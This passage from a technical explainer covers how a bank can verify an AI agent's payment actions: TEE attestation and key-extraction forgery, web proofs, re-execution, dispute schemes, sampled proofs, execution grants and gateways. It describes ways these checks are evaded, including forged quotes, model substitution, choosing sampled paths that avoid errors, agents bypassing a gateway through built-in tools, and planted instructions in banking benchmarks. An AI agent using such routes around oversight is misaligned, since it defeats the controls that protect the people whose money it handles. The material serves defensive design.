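With a key obtained through TEE.fail, the company could forge a quote for version 12 of the matching program, on current firmware, with the bank's nonce, the right action digest and the result "pass". Every check in the bank's list would succeed even if the program had never run. *πCreds* states that extracting the key "completely invalidates attestation guarantees". The nonce gives no protection, because the forger can include it in the quote. Revocation helps only after somebody discovers that the key has leaked.

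*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, reports that the TEE.fail researchers forged a TDX quote that verified at Intel's highest trust level despite its nonsensical measurements. The post also notes that their demonstrations used a non-production system and a test network, so they are not evidence that anyone has stolen money this way.

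Nvidia's GPU reports can't be trusted once the processor's quote is compromised. Chuang and colleagues presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own and passed Nvidia's attestation while the work ran without TEE protection. The researchers told SecurityWeek that the confidential virtual machine is the trust anchor for the GPU, so breaking the virtual machine's security also breaks the GPU's. The company could claim that an approved model wrote a payment order when a cheaper one did.

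How much this matters depends on whom the bank is guarding against. An agent that has read a planted email can't open a server and install a circuit board, so a quote from a server in the company's own building is still good evidence that the agent did not skip the invoice check. The quote is weak evidence if the attacker is an employee with access to both the server room and the payment system. Such an employee could buy the equipment for a few hundred dollars, which is little compared with a payment of 48,000 euros, although forging an invoice would often be easier.

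The problem is unlikely to be fixed soon. Chuang and colleagues trace it to how server processors encrypt memory, and Intel has indicated that it cannot change this with an update to existing chips. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for robust hardware fixes is not realistic. *PAL\*M* excludes physical attacks from its analysis.

### Proof of location and custody

The main response so far has been to check where the machine is. According to Chuang and colleagues, several projects that rely on TEEs have begun to verify that the hardware is in a secure cloud data centre, and some also accept only individually listed processors. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes this kind of assurance for confidential virtual machines.

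For the supplier payment, the company would rent a server from a cloud provider. The provider would give the bank a signed list of the processors in its data centres, and the bank would check that the processor identified in the quote's certificate is on the list. The bank would reject a quote signed with a key taken from a server in the company's own building, because that server's processor is not on the list. If the work involves a GPU, the list must include the GPU too, or the bank could accept a GPU report from another machine.

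The provider has to keep the list accurate. It should remove a processor before selling the server second-hand, because the buyer could otherwise extract a key that the bank still accepts. The bank also has to get the list directly from the provider, since the company could leave a removed processor on its own copy.

Renting an AWS Nitro enclave, as Jin and colleagues did, gives a similar result without a list. The bank then depends on one company, Amazon, both to sign the quote and to keep custody of the hardware.

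A company that insists on using its own hardware could vouch for it instead. In *TEE Anchor*, an organisation endorses the machines it holds, and the IETF's architecture suggests that owners run an endorser for their own devices. This stops an outsider from passing off a machine at home as one of the company's. It doesn't help a bank that suspects somebody inside the company, because the endorsement and the quote both come from the company.

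Imamura applies the same reasoning to audits of private code. A neutral party should host the TEE that issues the certificates, because a developer who hosts it could forge a verdict and a hostile host could steal the source code. Imamura considers cloud providers natural candidates, since they tightly control access to their data centres and often keep the locations secret.

Hosting servers with a cloud provider makes a physical attack harder but still possible. De Meulemeester and colleagues name rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and legal compulsion as ways to reach a server in a data centre. To forge the evidence for one supplier payment, an employee of the company would need help from someone at the provider who has access to a server on the list.

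## Transcripts, re-execution and sampled checks

The bank doesn't always need a cryptographic proof or a TEE quote. If it only wants to know whether the account number came from the supplier's own website, a record of the company's connection to that site is enough, as long as the company cannot forge it. For other claims, somebody can run the computation again or check a few random parts of it. These methods take much less computation than a full proof, but some of them miss small changes, and others detect a false result only after the money has gone.

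### Transcripts from a named server

Most websites and model services use TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS, which encrypts a connection and confirms the server's name. The company cannot prove to the bank what the supplier's site sent by recording the connection. Both ends of a TLS connection hold the same encryption keys, so the company could use them to forge any reply.

A web proof prevents this by adding a third party, the notary. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, describe the steps, which for the supplier payment are as follows:

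1. The company's software and the notary open the TLS connection jointly, so that neither can complete it alone.
2. The supplier's server replies as it would to any visitor. Only the company can read the reply.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the whole exchange without seeing its contents.
4. The company shows the bank the parts it chooses, such as the account number, and hides others, such as a password.
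5. The bank checks those parts against the notary's signature and the server's name.

A web proof could replace the matching program if an outside firm hosts the company's accounts. The company would prove that the firm's server returned invoice 1107, reveal only the total and the account number, and let the bank compare them with the payment. If the company runs the accounting server itself, the proof shows only what that server returned.

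Grigor and colleagues use web proofs in VET (Verifiable Execution Traces), a framework for showing that an agent's output came from a declared configuration and not from whoever operates the agent's server. An Agent Identity Document sets out the configuration, listing for the model and each tool the web address, hashes of the code that writes requests and reads replies, and the means of verification, such as the notary's public key. A hash of the document is the agent's identifier. The verifier checks the evidence for each component and confirms that the evidence is consistent across components, for example that the request to the model contains the data an earlier tool returned.

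The framework also accepts other evidence, including traffic signed by a TEE proxy, a program that runs in a TEE and forwards requests to a server. The proxy is faster than a web proof, but it handles the data unencrypted, so a compromised TEE could expose passwords and private prompts. The table gives average times for a 500-byte request and a 1-kilobyte reply.

| Model | Direct call | TEE proxy | Web proof, 1st message | Web proof, 32nd message |
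|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s | 3.30 s | 7.30 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s | 2.46 s | 6.61 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s | 5.34 s | 8.86 s |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.33 s | 5.94 s |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.06 s | 1.59 s | 6.03 s |

The overhead of web proofs grows with the length of a conversation, because each request to a model repeats the whole conversation so far and the joint connection takes longer to set up for more data. Grigor and colleagues summarise the overhead as typically below three times the duration of a direct call. That holds for first messages, but by the 32nd message four of the five models exceed it, and Mistral 3B takes almost eight times as long as a direct call. The notarised calls for a full session of 32 messages took 136 seconds, about 2.4 times the estimate for direct calls to Claude Haiku 4.5.

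VeriTrade, a trading agent built to test the framework, fetches public market data through a TEE proxy and asks Claude Haiku 4.5 for a decision, with a web proof for the model's reply. A decision took 5.80 seconds on average, compared with 4.20 seconds when the model call also went through a TEE proxy. VeriTrade uses the slower method to keep the prompts and the access key out of the proxy. Both times fit easily within the bank's 300-second window.

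### What the notary adds to the trust

A notary that colludes with the company can sign a conversation that never took place, so the company must not run the only notary. Anyone who steals a notary's signing key can also sign a fake conversation. Grigor and colleagues suggest splitting the role among several independent organisations or running the notary inside a TEE. Using a TEE made their 32-message sessions about 12 percent slower.

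For the supplier payment, the bank could be the notary. It would then not depend on an outside notary, and it would still learn only what the company chose to reveal. It would also know when the connection took place, which matters because VET does not protect against replay. The company could present last month's page, with the supplier's old account number, as if it were today's. With an outside notary, the bank could guard against this by requiring the company to include the bank's nonce in its request to the supplier's site and later reveal that request.

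The limit on data size may be a more immediate obstacle. The public notary in the tests accepted 4 kilobytes of outgoing data per session, which a long email with an invoice can exceed. A notary that the researchers ran themselves accepted 64 kilobytes.

Like the quote in Jin and colleagues' enclave test, a web proof of a model's reply shows which server answered but not which model produced the reply. Even with such a proof, the operator can ask many times and present only the most convenient answer.

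### Running the computation again

Because the matching program is deterministic, the simplest check is to run it again and compare the results. A checking service could do this in about the time the first run took. The company would have to show the service its invoices, and the bank would have to trust the service, but neither would need a proof system.

Checking a computation by re-running it is harder with a language model, because rounding makes the result depend on the order of the steps. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4 in that order. The first sum is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A GPU splits long sums among many small processors, so the order can vary between runs. Most of the differences are tiny, but one can change which of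 two almost equally likely words the model picks, and so alter the rest of the reply.

Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, a preprint from the company Genupixel, proposes that each agent's certificate state how well its output can be repeated. The commitment has three levels:

| Level | What a rerun must produce |
|---|---|
| Full | Exactly the same output |
| Statistical | An output whose similarity is above a set threshold |
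| None | Nothing, but the agent loses one level of trust |

The main similarity score is the share of character positions at which the two texts agree. Two nearly identical texts can score low, because one extra letter near the beginning shifts everything after it.

Zhou tested nine models from seven providers, with random sampling turned off. Pairs of replies from the same model had an average similarity score of 0.538, compared with 0.114 for pairs from different models. Claude Haiku 4.5's replies were almost identical to each other, at 0.987, while Kimi K2.5's scored only 0.169. Zhou reports 5,400 calls, but the 9 models, 100 prompts and 10 repetitions described would make 9,000.

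Results for honest and substituted models overlap a lot, even though their averages differ. At the best threshold, 0.146, the rates of false alarms and missed substitutions add up to about 43 percent. If the two rates are equal, one comparison wrongly rejects an honest model about a fifth of the time. At that rate, a bank that required a model to pass ten comparisons in a row would refuse an honest company about 90 percent of the time.

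For a payment order, the bank could compare only the fields that matter. If both runs produce the same amount and account number, a different greeting in the covering note is harmless.

In a second experiment, Zhou trained hidden misbehaviour into three open models and tried to detect the altered versions by replay. Ten prompts caught them about 99 percent of the time, because the training had also changed their ordinary replies. Someone who alters a model more carefully might avoid this. Zhou therefore gives a bound that doesn't depend on the method of alteration. If a substituted model passes `n` checks on random prompts, then with confidence 1 − α the share of prompts on which it would fail is at most:

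```
1 - α^(1/n)
```

If 100 sampled prompts all pass the check, up to 4.5 percent of all prompts could still fail it, at 99 percent confidence. With 500, the limit falls to 0.9 percent. This is useful for a yearly audit but gives little assurance about a single payment, because the prompts that would fail could be exactly those that involve more than 40,000 euros. The auditor also needs the same version of the model, which the provider may have withdrawn by the time of the audit.

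When agents work in a chain, replaying one agent also doesn't check the input it got from the agent before it. If the accounts agent feeds the payments agent and nobody can replay the accounts agent, a successful replay of the payments agent shows only that it faithfully processed whatever it received.

### Accepting first and disputing later

An optimistic scheme saves money by not checking most results. It accepts each result unless somebody objects within a fixed period, the dispute window. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, adapted this idea to floating-point models. The model's owner first publishes commitments to the weights and to the sequence of operations. A run then proceeds as follows:

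1. The prover runs the model, publishes a commitment to the input and output, and puts down a deposit.
2. Anyone with the input may run the model again. If the results differ by more than rounding can explain, they can open a dispute and put down a deposit of their own.
3. The prover splits the computation into parts and commits to the values that enter and leave each one. The challenger picks the first part whose output is wrong.
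4. They repeat this on the chosen part until a single operation remains, such as one matrix multiplication.
5. A small committee reruns that operation, or the prover has to show that its result lies within the worst possible rounding error. The loser forfeits money.

The tolerances come from running each operation on four types of GPU and recording how much the results differ. They are 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the worst-case bounds for language models. In the tests, no attempt to change a model's answer within the measured tolerances succeeded, while up to 2.4 percent of attacks on the Qwen3-8B model succeeded under the worst-case bounds.

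The scheme adds 0.3 percent to the running time of that model. A dispute takes 11 to 13 rounds if each round splits the computation in two, and the challenger repeats 0.39 to 1.24 times the work of a full run. In a test on a smaller model, about three rounds were enough when each round split the computation into 12 or more parts.

None of this helps once the bank has made an irreversible payment. Suppose the dispute window is one hour. The bank pays 48,000 euros at 10:03, and at 10:40 a challenger shows that the company ran an altered model. The challenger wins the dispute, but the fraudster has already moved the money. Yao and colleagues avoid this problem for the fee for running the model, which their design releases only after the window has closed.

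The bank could do the same and hold the 48,000 euros until 11:03. By then the invoice check would be an hour old, so the bank would have to check the invoice, the balance and the sanctions list again before releasing the money. Someone also has to be willing to challenge the result, and they need comparable hardware and the full input, which may include a private email.

Alternatively, the company could deposit enough money to cover the loss. A deposit of 48,000 euros would compensate the bank if somebody detects the fraud in time. Deterring the fraud takes far more when detection is unlikely. Yao and colleagues calculate the chance of catching a cheat from the share of runs that somebody checks and the rate `m` at which a check misses fraud:

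```
chance of detection = (share audited + share challenged) * (1 - m)
penalty > gain from cheating / chance of detection
```

The second line is a simplified form of their rule and ignores false alarms. In their example, 5 percent of runs are checked. At that rate, a penalty of just over 20 cents is enough to deter a provider that would save 1 cent by running a cheaper model. Deterring a thief who would gain 48,000 euros would take a deposit of about 960,000 euros. The deposit would also have to stay locked until the fraud would normally be discovered, and the real supplier might not ask about an unpaid invoice for 30 days.

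*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant that can settle whether an answer is correct before the payment. Two servers run the model, and the bank assumes that at least one of them is honest. The bank accepts the answer if they agree. Otherwise, the servers narrow down where they differ in a similar way, and the bank learns which one is right. This roughly doubles the computation required. Two honest servers with different GPUs may also disagree because of rounding, so the bank would need tolerances like those of Yao and colleagues.

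### Opening a few random paths

The main protocol of Anchuri and colleagues needs only one server. A neural network consists of layers of neurons, and each neuron holds a number, its activation, calculated from the neurons in the layer before. If `a_i` are those earlier activations, `w_ij` the model's weights and `φ` a fixed function, then:

```
a_j = φ( sum of w_ij * a_i )
```

The server runs the model and commits to every activation with a Merkle tree. The bank chooses a random path only after this commitment, taking one neuron in each layer from the output back to the input. For each neuron on the path, the server reveals its value and the activations and weights that feed into it, and the bank recalculates the value. A published commitment to the weights stops the server from substituting different weights.

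The researchers first considered checking isolated neurons, but models that give different answers often have similar activations in the early layers, so a random check there would not distinguish them. A path always includes the late layers and connects the output to the real input.

On Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, they compared the protocol with zkLLM on the same computer:

| | Random path | zkLLM |
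|---|---|---|
| Prover's time | 5.8 ms to commit | 388.3 s to prove |
| Size | About 3.4 MB | 183 kB |
| Time to check | 12.44 ms | 2.36 s |

The commitment is about 67,000 times faster than the proof. The committed tensors had only 64 rows, presumably one for each text token, so a long email would take longer. The protocol also reveals some weights and activations, which makes it unsuitable for a secret model.

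The path test by Anchuri and colleagues provides weaker security than zkLLM. The evidence is strongest for detecting a server that runs a different model and honestly reports that model's activations. The test distinguished the chat version of Llama-2-7B from its base version on all 25 texts. Anchuri and colleagues also tried to forge activations that would fit the wrong output, and none of about 3.5 million paths came close to passing. These results cover particular attacks, and security against arbitrary cheating strategies remains an open problem for language models.

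However, a cheating server may need to change very little. If it alters one neuron in a layer of 4,096, a random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing through that neuron.

### How many paths the bank should open

Suppose a fraction `f` of all possible paths would fail the check, and the bank opens `k` of them. Each path passes with probability 1 − `f`, so all of them pass with probability (1 − `f`)^`k`. The chance of catching the cheat is therefore:

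```
1 - (1 - f)^k
```

The last column of the table is an upper limit because it counts 3.4 MB for every path, even though paths through the same layers can share some of the data.

| Share of paths that fail | 1 path | 10 paths | 50 paths | Paths for a 99% chance | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | Almost 100% | 7 | 24 MB |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 99.5% | 44 | 150 MB |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 459 | 1.6 GB |
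| 1 in 4,096 | 0.02% | 0.24% | 1.2% | 18,861 | 64 GB |

At 100 megabits a second, 44 paths take about 12 seconds to send and 459 take about two minutes. Sending the paths in the last row would take almost an hour and a half, so sampling can't protect a payment against a change to a single neuron.

The formula assumes that the bank draws each path independently, by the same random procedure, after the server has made its commitment. If all 50 paths start from the same output neuron, they may all miss an error elsewhere, and the true chance of detection can be close to that of a single path. The bank also has to choose the paths itself. If the server derived them from a hash of its own commitment, as in the Fiat–Shamir transform, it could keep changing its commitment until the hash gave paths that avoid the error. At a detection rate of 65 percent, that would take about three attempts on average.

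Anchuri and colleagues argue that a low chance of detection per query is often acceptable, because a provider that cheats regularly will eventually be caught and punished. This argument applies to a company that sells model runs and wants to save on computing costs, but a thief who needs only one false payment order isn't deterred by the risk of being caught on later queries. For the supplier payment, the bank can therefore rely only on the paths it opens before the payment goes through.

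### Activation fingerprints

If the bank or a checking service can run the model itself, it needs much less data from the company. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) describes a fingerprint that a server makes while the model generates text. For every 32 new text tokens, the server takes the 128 largest activations in the last layer and packs them into 258 bytes. It uses the largest values because rounding affects them less than it affects small ones. A payment order of 60 text tokens would need two fingerprints, plus one for the prompt.

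The verifier runs the same model on the whole text, including the reply. The model can process all the tokens at once, which is much faster than generating them one by one. The verifier then compares the model's largest activations with the fingerprint, allowing for small differences. Both runs use the same text, so this check avoids the main problem with comparing two replies, which is that an early difference in wording can change the rest.

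On a model with 13 billion parameters, making the fingerprint added 0.26 milliseconds per text token, and checking it took 81 milliseconds. The test allows up to 38 of the 128 values to differ in their exponent, the part of a floating-point number that gives its rough size. Honest runs across different GPUs and software settings had at most 28 mismatches, while runs with a secretly altered prompt had at least 67 and runs with another model had at least 125. The method made no errors in these experiments, but Ong and colleagues warn that it may miss small changes to a prompt or slight retraining of a model.

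The fingerprint shows that the model read the text but not that it wrote it, which is a more serious gap for a payment. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that a server could let a cheaper model write the reply and use the right model only to compute the fingerprint. Similarly, a dishonest employee could type a payment order to a fraudster's account, run it through the approved model and obtain a valid fingerprint. The verifier could close much of this gap, because its own run also gives the probability the model assigned to each text token. If the company has to use the model's most likely choices, the verifier can reject an order whose account number the model would not have written, with some tolerance for near ties.

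## What the verifier must trust, and how to choose

A proof, a quote or a transcript from the company can show the bank at most that the matching program returned "pass" on this payment. The bank still relies on people and ordinary software to choose the right program, maintain the list of acceptable versions and stop money leaving by another route. A mistake in any of these can make valid evidence useless.

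### Trust that no evidence removes

| What the bank relies on | Example of a failure | Result for the supplier payment |
|---|---|---|
| The author of the requirement | The rule compares the amount but not the account number | The company proves "pass" for a payment to a fraudster's account |
| The registry of keys and expected measurements | Somebody adds the hash of a stub that always returns "pass" | Every payment passes, with or without an invoice |
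| The verifier's own code | An update drops the comparison of action digests | A proof about a 12-euro invoice releases 48,000 euros |
| The clock and the replay store | The store loses its record of used nonces | The bank pays the supplier twice |
| The truth of the inputs | A forged invoice is in the company's system | The program correctly matches the payment to the forgery |
| The absence of another route | A file-upload service accepts payments without evidence | The agent pays without running the program |

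Anyone who can add a hash to the registry can get any payment accepted without attacking the cryptography, so the bank should treat adding a hash as a high-risk action that requires two approvers and a delay before the entry takes effect. Removals can take effect immediately because the worst they can cause is a refused payment.

The agent must not supply any part of the registry either. *The Action Evidence Boundary for Consequential Agent Effects* (Schrock, 2026), another individual Internet-Draft, requires the relying party to fix its accepted keys, software versions, action definitions and age limits before it evaluates a request. The relying party must therefore ignore any verification key that arrives with the evidence.

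Wu and colleagues limit the damage that a careless author can do by dividing the rules into two policies. At the bank, the risk department could write the root policy `K`, which requires the invoice check, and the team that runs the payment service could write an operational policy `P`. The service team may add requirements, but it may not remove or reinterpret those in `K`. An action needs the approval of both policies, so adding `P` can only shrink the set of allowed actions:

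```
Allow(K, P) ⊆ Allow(K, no operational policy)
```

This stops the service team from dropping the invoice check to speed up payments, but it doesn't help if the risk department forgot about account numbers when it wrote `K`.

In practice, an agent can bypass a check by reaching the action another way. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that checks an agent's tool calls on a separate machine. In tests with two agent programs whose built-in shell, file and web tools were left on, the model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action and never called the gateway. Kodathala suggests scanning the agent's configuration for overlapping tools, blocking its network access except through the gateway, or, most effectively, keeping all long-lived credentials on the gateway. For payments, this means only the enforcement point should hold the credentials for the payment network.

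Schrock's draft requires a relying party to document every route that bypasses the check, including administrators' consoles and direct database access. The party may not claim complete control unless the protected system rejects those routes or applies equivalent checks to them. The draft also forbids calling a system "enforcement" if it only observes requests.

### Between the authorised payment and the executed one

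Suppose the agent asks the bank to pay 48,000 euros to "supplier 1107". The program checks the account number in that supplier's record at 10:02, somebody edits the record at 10:03, and the payment software looks up the account again at 10:04. The digest of the request hasn't changed and the proof is still valid, but the money goes to the new account. Schrock warns that other values can change in this way, such as a payment provider's default settings, an exchange rate or the latest version of a piece of software.

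Designers have three main remedies, and each covers cases that the others miss.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Check at the last point that can refuse | A decision based on facts that have since changed | A component behind that point that alters the payment |
| Execute exactly the bytes that the bank hashed | A changed account, amount or default value | Paying twice, or paying from an account that is now empty |
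| Issue a single-use execution grant | Paying twice, or paying after the bank withdraws permission | Payment software that ignores the grant |

The bytes fix the payment only if they include everything that affects it. Schrock requires a definition for each type of action that lists all such fields, and the enforcement point must refuse the action if it cannot determine every one. *OASNT* (Thallapelly, 2026), an individual draft from the company OmniArx, leaves the choice of fields open. In an OASNT token, a key on a person's device signs the action and the text that the device displayed. The draft's sample payment has only an amount and a payee, so a bank that copied it would leave the currency and the account to debit unprotected.

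Even a complete record can be out of date. Thallapelly gives the example of an account balance included in the action. If the balance changes after the approval, the digest still matches, because the bank computes the digest from the same stored number. The bank therefore has to read the balance again before paying.

### Execution grants and their tests

Wu and colleagues propose the single-use grant. Their example is a transfer of 7,500 USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, from a treasury account to a recipient called Alice. The root policy allows up to 10,000 and the operational policy up to 9,000. The policies also demand evidence that Alice is on a list of approved recipients, that the balance is sufficient and that enough people have approved. The transfer then goes through these stages:

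1. The system evaluates the complete transfer and records the decision in a release contract, along with hashes of the transfer, both policies, the evidence and the context. This contract gives nobody permission to pay.
2. An issuer verifies the contract and creates a grant for this one transfer, in the state "issued".
3. Just before payment, the enforcement point confirms that the transfer, the policy versions, the evidence and the context are all unchanged and that the evidence is still valid.
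4. It marks the grant as "consumed" and makes the transfer in one indivisible step.

A grant can also end as "expired" or "revoked", and no grant returns to "issued". If somebody changes the recipient from Alice to Bob, the transfer's hash changes and the grant no longer applies.

Besides the fixed test cases, Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials with 32 simultaneous requests to use the same grant, and exactly one request succeeded in each trial. They also ran 100 races between a payment request and a revocation request, and no payment went through after a revocation. During development, they found one ambiguity, when the program that decides and the program that checks its decisions returned different reasons for refusing a transfer without a recipient.

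These results support the logic of the design more than its use in a bank. The software kept its grants in the memory of a single process, protected by a lock, and simulated the payment in the same process. The tests did not include multiple servers or an outside payment network, both of which a bank has.

The rule that nothing may change is also strict. The example's context contains the exact balance and the ledger's version number, so an unrelated payment from the account would cancel the grant, as with the data hash in *Insuring Every Action*. A new policy version also cancels every outstanding grant, even if it would allow the same transfer.

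The indivisible step is harder to achieve when the payment leaves the bank's own systems. Schrock accepts that no local database can update in a single step with a remote provider, and instead puts the steps in a safe order. The bank uses up the permission first, then saves a record that it is about to send this payment under a unique identifier, and only then contacts the payment network. If the server crashes and restarts, it must treat any of these records that lacks a final result as uncertain, because the message may already have left. Only an authenticated answer from the network that matches the original payment can resolve that uncertainty.

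If the network confirms that it made no payment, the old permission stays used up and the agent has to start again. This may delay a payment that never left the bank, but sending the payment before recording the permission as used would risk paying 48,000 euros twice, which is worse.

### Separating the program that pays from the program that judges

The bank's payment program shouldn't have to understand every proof format. *An External Verifier Contract for Agent Authorization Decisions* (Kondoju, 2026) separates the payment program, called the host, from the program that verifies the evidence. It is an individual Internet-Draft from the vendor Bolyra, dated July 2026 and expiring in January 2027.

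The host starts the verifier as a separate process and passes it one JSON record with the evidence, details of the request and the current time. The verifier returns one record containing "allow" or "deny", then exits. The host cannot read the evidence, so the bank can replace a signature verifier with a zero-knowledge proof verifier without changing how the payment program communicates with the verifier.

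The host trusts only the verifier it chose to start and the settings it gave that verifier. It must not rely on the type that a verifier reports for itself, because a faulty or hostile verifier could report that it checks zero-knowledge proofs when it does not.

Most of the draft's rules concern a verifier that misbehaves. They are fail-closed, meaning the host refuses the action whenever the result is unclear.

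| What happens | What a careless host might do | What the draft requires |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier prints "allow" and exits with an error code | Pay because of the "allow" | Ignore the output and refuse |
| It prints "allow" after the deadline | Pay late | Stop the process at the deadline and refuse |
| It prints two verdicts | Read the first and ignore the second | Refuse unless there is exactly one |
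| It prints other text around a valid "allow" | Search the output for the verdict | Refuse |
| It never stops printing | Run out of memory | Limit the output, stop the process and refuse |
| It returns "allow" with a nonce that the host has already recorded | Pay again | Record every nonce before acting, and refuse if any is a repeat |

Extra text is a realistic problem because some proof libraries write progress messages directly to the output. Kondoju supplies 26 small test verifiers, most of which deliberately break one rule. They produce 27 test cases for a host, and two sample hosts, in JavaScript and Rust, pass them all. Kondoju calls these hosts independent, but the project maintains both alongside the draft. The tests also cannot show that a host saves the nonce before it pays, because the order matters only if the host crashes between the two steps.

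The contract protects the bank from crashes and garbled output but not from a wrong verdict, because a verifier that always returns a well-formed "allow" would satisfy every rule in the table.

The draft would also need changes before a bank could use it for the supplier payment. Its required request fields identify the agent, its project, program and model, and the permissions it wants, but not the amount or the payee. The bank and the verifier would have to agree on where to put the action digest. The default limits are 1 MiB for the request and a recommended 10 seconds for the verdict. A Groth16 proof or a quote fits easily within these limits, but Sable's proof of a 4,096-token text is more than 130 times too large and takes almost 19 seconds to check.

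### The case for doing without a proof

A sceptical engineer at the bank might object that the bank could compute the answer itself instead of verifying somebody else's. Thallapelly builds OASNT on a similar principle, that the verifier never relies on the token for anything it can compute itself, such as the action digest.

Kodathala's gateway blocks dangerous tool calls using signatures and ordinary policy, without any proof of computation. It verifies a keyed hash on each user message to confirm who sent it, then checks every tool call against rules about that user's role and the call's arguments. In a test of eight simulated attacks on 15 models, the models that faced all eight refused between 38 and 100 percent of them, and the gateway blocked all the remaining dangerous calls. Kodathala acknowledges that this result was guaranteed, because the policy denied those tools to that user.

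The banking test is more informative. Kodathala ran two models on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a public benchmark for planted instructions, with 20 task-attack pairs per condition. The main rule allowed payments only to known payees. The gateway blocked seven calls that served the attacker, including payments and two password changes, but also one legitimate first payment to a new payee. Both models completed 80 percent of ordinary tasks, down from 100 percent, so there were presumably only about five such tasks.

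However, the attackers' success rate was already zero without the gateway, so this benchmark shows the gateway's drawbacks more clearly than its benefits. Kodathala also attributes the blocked calls to the list of known payees, not to the signatures. A planted instruction acts through the legitimate user's agent, so the signature is genuine.

In the supplier example, the lost payment matters more than the seven blocked calls, because the company's supplier is also new. A list of known payees would block the 48,000 euro payment even if the invoice were genuine. It would also let a misled agent pay 480,000 euros to an existing supplier, unless another rule limited the amount.

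The company could instead have a person approve every new payee. Approving ten new suppliers a month at ten minutes each takes less than two hours and costs far less than writing and auditing a circuit. A proof becomes competitive when a company has many new payees, or when its payments need checks on amounts and duplicates that nobody has time to make by hand.

### Where a proof earns its cost

Keeping data private is the best reason to require a proof, though it applies less often than it might seem. If one invoice with the supplier's signature is enough to justify the payment, the company can send the bank that invoice, and the bank can check the payment against it. The bank learns about one purchase, and nobody has to build a proof system. But to confirm that the company hasn't already paid the invoice, a program has to search the company's payment records, and a fraud rule may depend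 on every order the company has placed. Few companies would send their bank all of that, so a proof or a quote is worth the trouble in these cases.

A computation being too large to repeat is a weaker reason to require a proof, at least a cryptographic one. A program that occupies the bank's processor for one second executes perhaps 3 billion instructions. At the illustrative rate of a million instructions a second, a zkVM would take 50 minutes to prove that run and would save the bank one second. For Sable, the 32-billion-parameter model takes about 2 seconds to run on a suitable GPU, while one processor core takes almost 19 seconds to check the proof. A bank with such a GPU could run the model again instead, because the model is open, the bank has to see the prompt anyway, and the integer version always gives the same output. The proof helps a bank that has no GPU, and FlashProve's approach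 helps when the model's weights are secret.

A TEE quote suits large computations better, because the program runs at nearly full speed and the bank can check the quote in milliseconds. If the company needs two minutes to compare a payment with ten years of transactions, the bank must allow more than the 30 seconds that suit a short program, but 300 seconds would be ample.

Proof also becomes more valuable when the prover belongs to another organisation. Within one company, the security team can run the check on a machine that the agent cannot reach and have that machine sign the result. Because the team controls the machine and can inspect it at any time, a signed "pass" is usually enough. The bank has no such control over the company's machines. It could ask for an audit, but an audit gives little assurance about a payment made months later.

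### Four actions compared

The windows below are starting points that fit the assumptions in this section, and a relying party should adjust them to its own losses and delays.

| Action | What the relying party checks itself | Evidence it requires | Window | If no evidence arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund of 30 euros | Original sale, card, daily total | None beyond the token and the agent's key | Lifetime of the token | Not applicable |
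| Supplier payment of 48,000 euros | Sanctions list, balance, total for this payee | Proof or quote for the matching program | 300 seconds for a proof, 30 for a quote | Keep the payment as a draft for a person |
| Deletion of a production database | Exact database, open connections, transaction log | Signed record of a test restore, and two approvals | 24 hours for the restore, 10 minutes for the approvals | Block access but erase nothing |
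| New access to customer records | Role rules, current status of the people involved | Approval by the owner of the records | 120 seconds | Refuse |

For a small refund, a proof would add nothing, because the shop's payment service can use its own record of the sale to check that the refund goes to the card that paid and does not exceed the price. The main risk is an agent that issues thousands of small refunds. A daily cap of 500 euros on total refunds would limit this, and a member of staff could review anything above it.

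For the supplier payment, the data are private and the prover is another organisation, so the bank should require evidence about the matching program. If the bank mainly fears a misled agent, a quote from a server in a cloud data centre is enough, and it allows the shorter window. If the bank also distrusts the company's staff, it should ask for a cryptographic proof and for invoices that carry the supplier's signature. Without the signature, an employee could make up an invoice and prove a perfect match. If no evidence arrives, the bank should hold the payment while someone at the company phones the supplier on a number the company already had, because a number on the invoice may belong to the fraudster.

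The database platform and the agent requesting a deletion usually belong to the same company, which removes most of the need for a cryptographic proof. The main thing to verify is that a backup works. Restoring 2 terabytes at 200 megabytes a second takes almost three hours, too long to do during the request, so the backup service should test a restore every day and sign the result. The platform can then confirm that it still has the log of all changes since that backup. The agent must have no access to the backups or to the key that signs the records.

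The request has to identify the database by a permanent identifier. If it uses the name "staging" and somebody has since pointed that name at the production system, the approved deletion destroys the wrong data. The platform can also reduce the risk by blocking access to the database for seven days before erasing anything. Any program that still needs the database will fail during that week, while an administrator can still restore access in minutes.

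For **a change of access rights**, the identity service already has the role rules and can apply them itself. It still needs a decision from the person responsible for the records, which OASNT was designed to provide. That person reads the request on their own device, which signs both the request and the displayed text. Thallapelly recommends a token lifetime of at most 120 seconds and has the verifier enforce its own limit, because the device could otherwise set a much longer lifetime. A valid token shows which text the device signed as displayed, but not that the person read or understood it.

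The service can also make the new right expire after a working day. Removing a right should need less evidence than granting one, since a delay gives an intruder more time to copy files. The exception is removing the last administrator's access, because an attacker could do this to lock everyone out.

### Floods, outages and overrides

The bank needs time to check evidence, but an attacker can send junk with almost no effort. One processor core can check about 1,000 Groth16 proofs a second but only three Sable proofs a minute. The bank should do the quick checks first and limit how many slow verifications it runs at once for each customer, so that one company's misled agent cannot hold up everyone else's payments.

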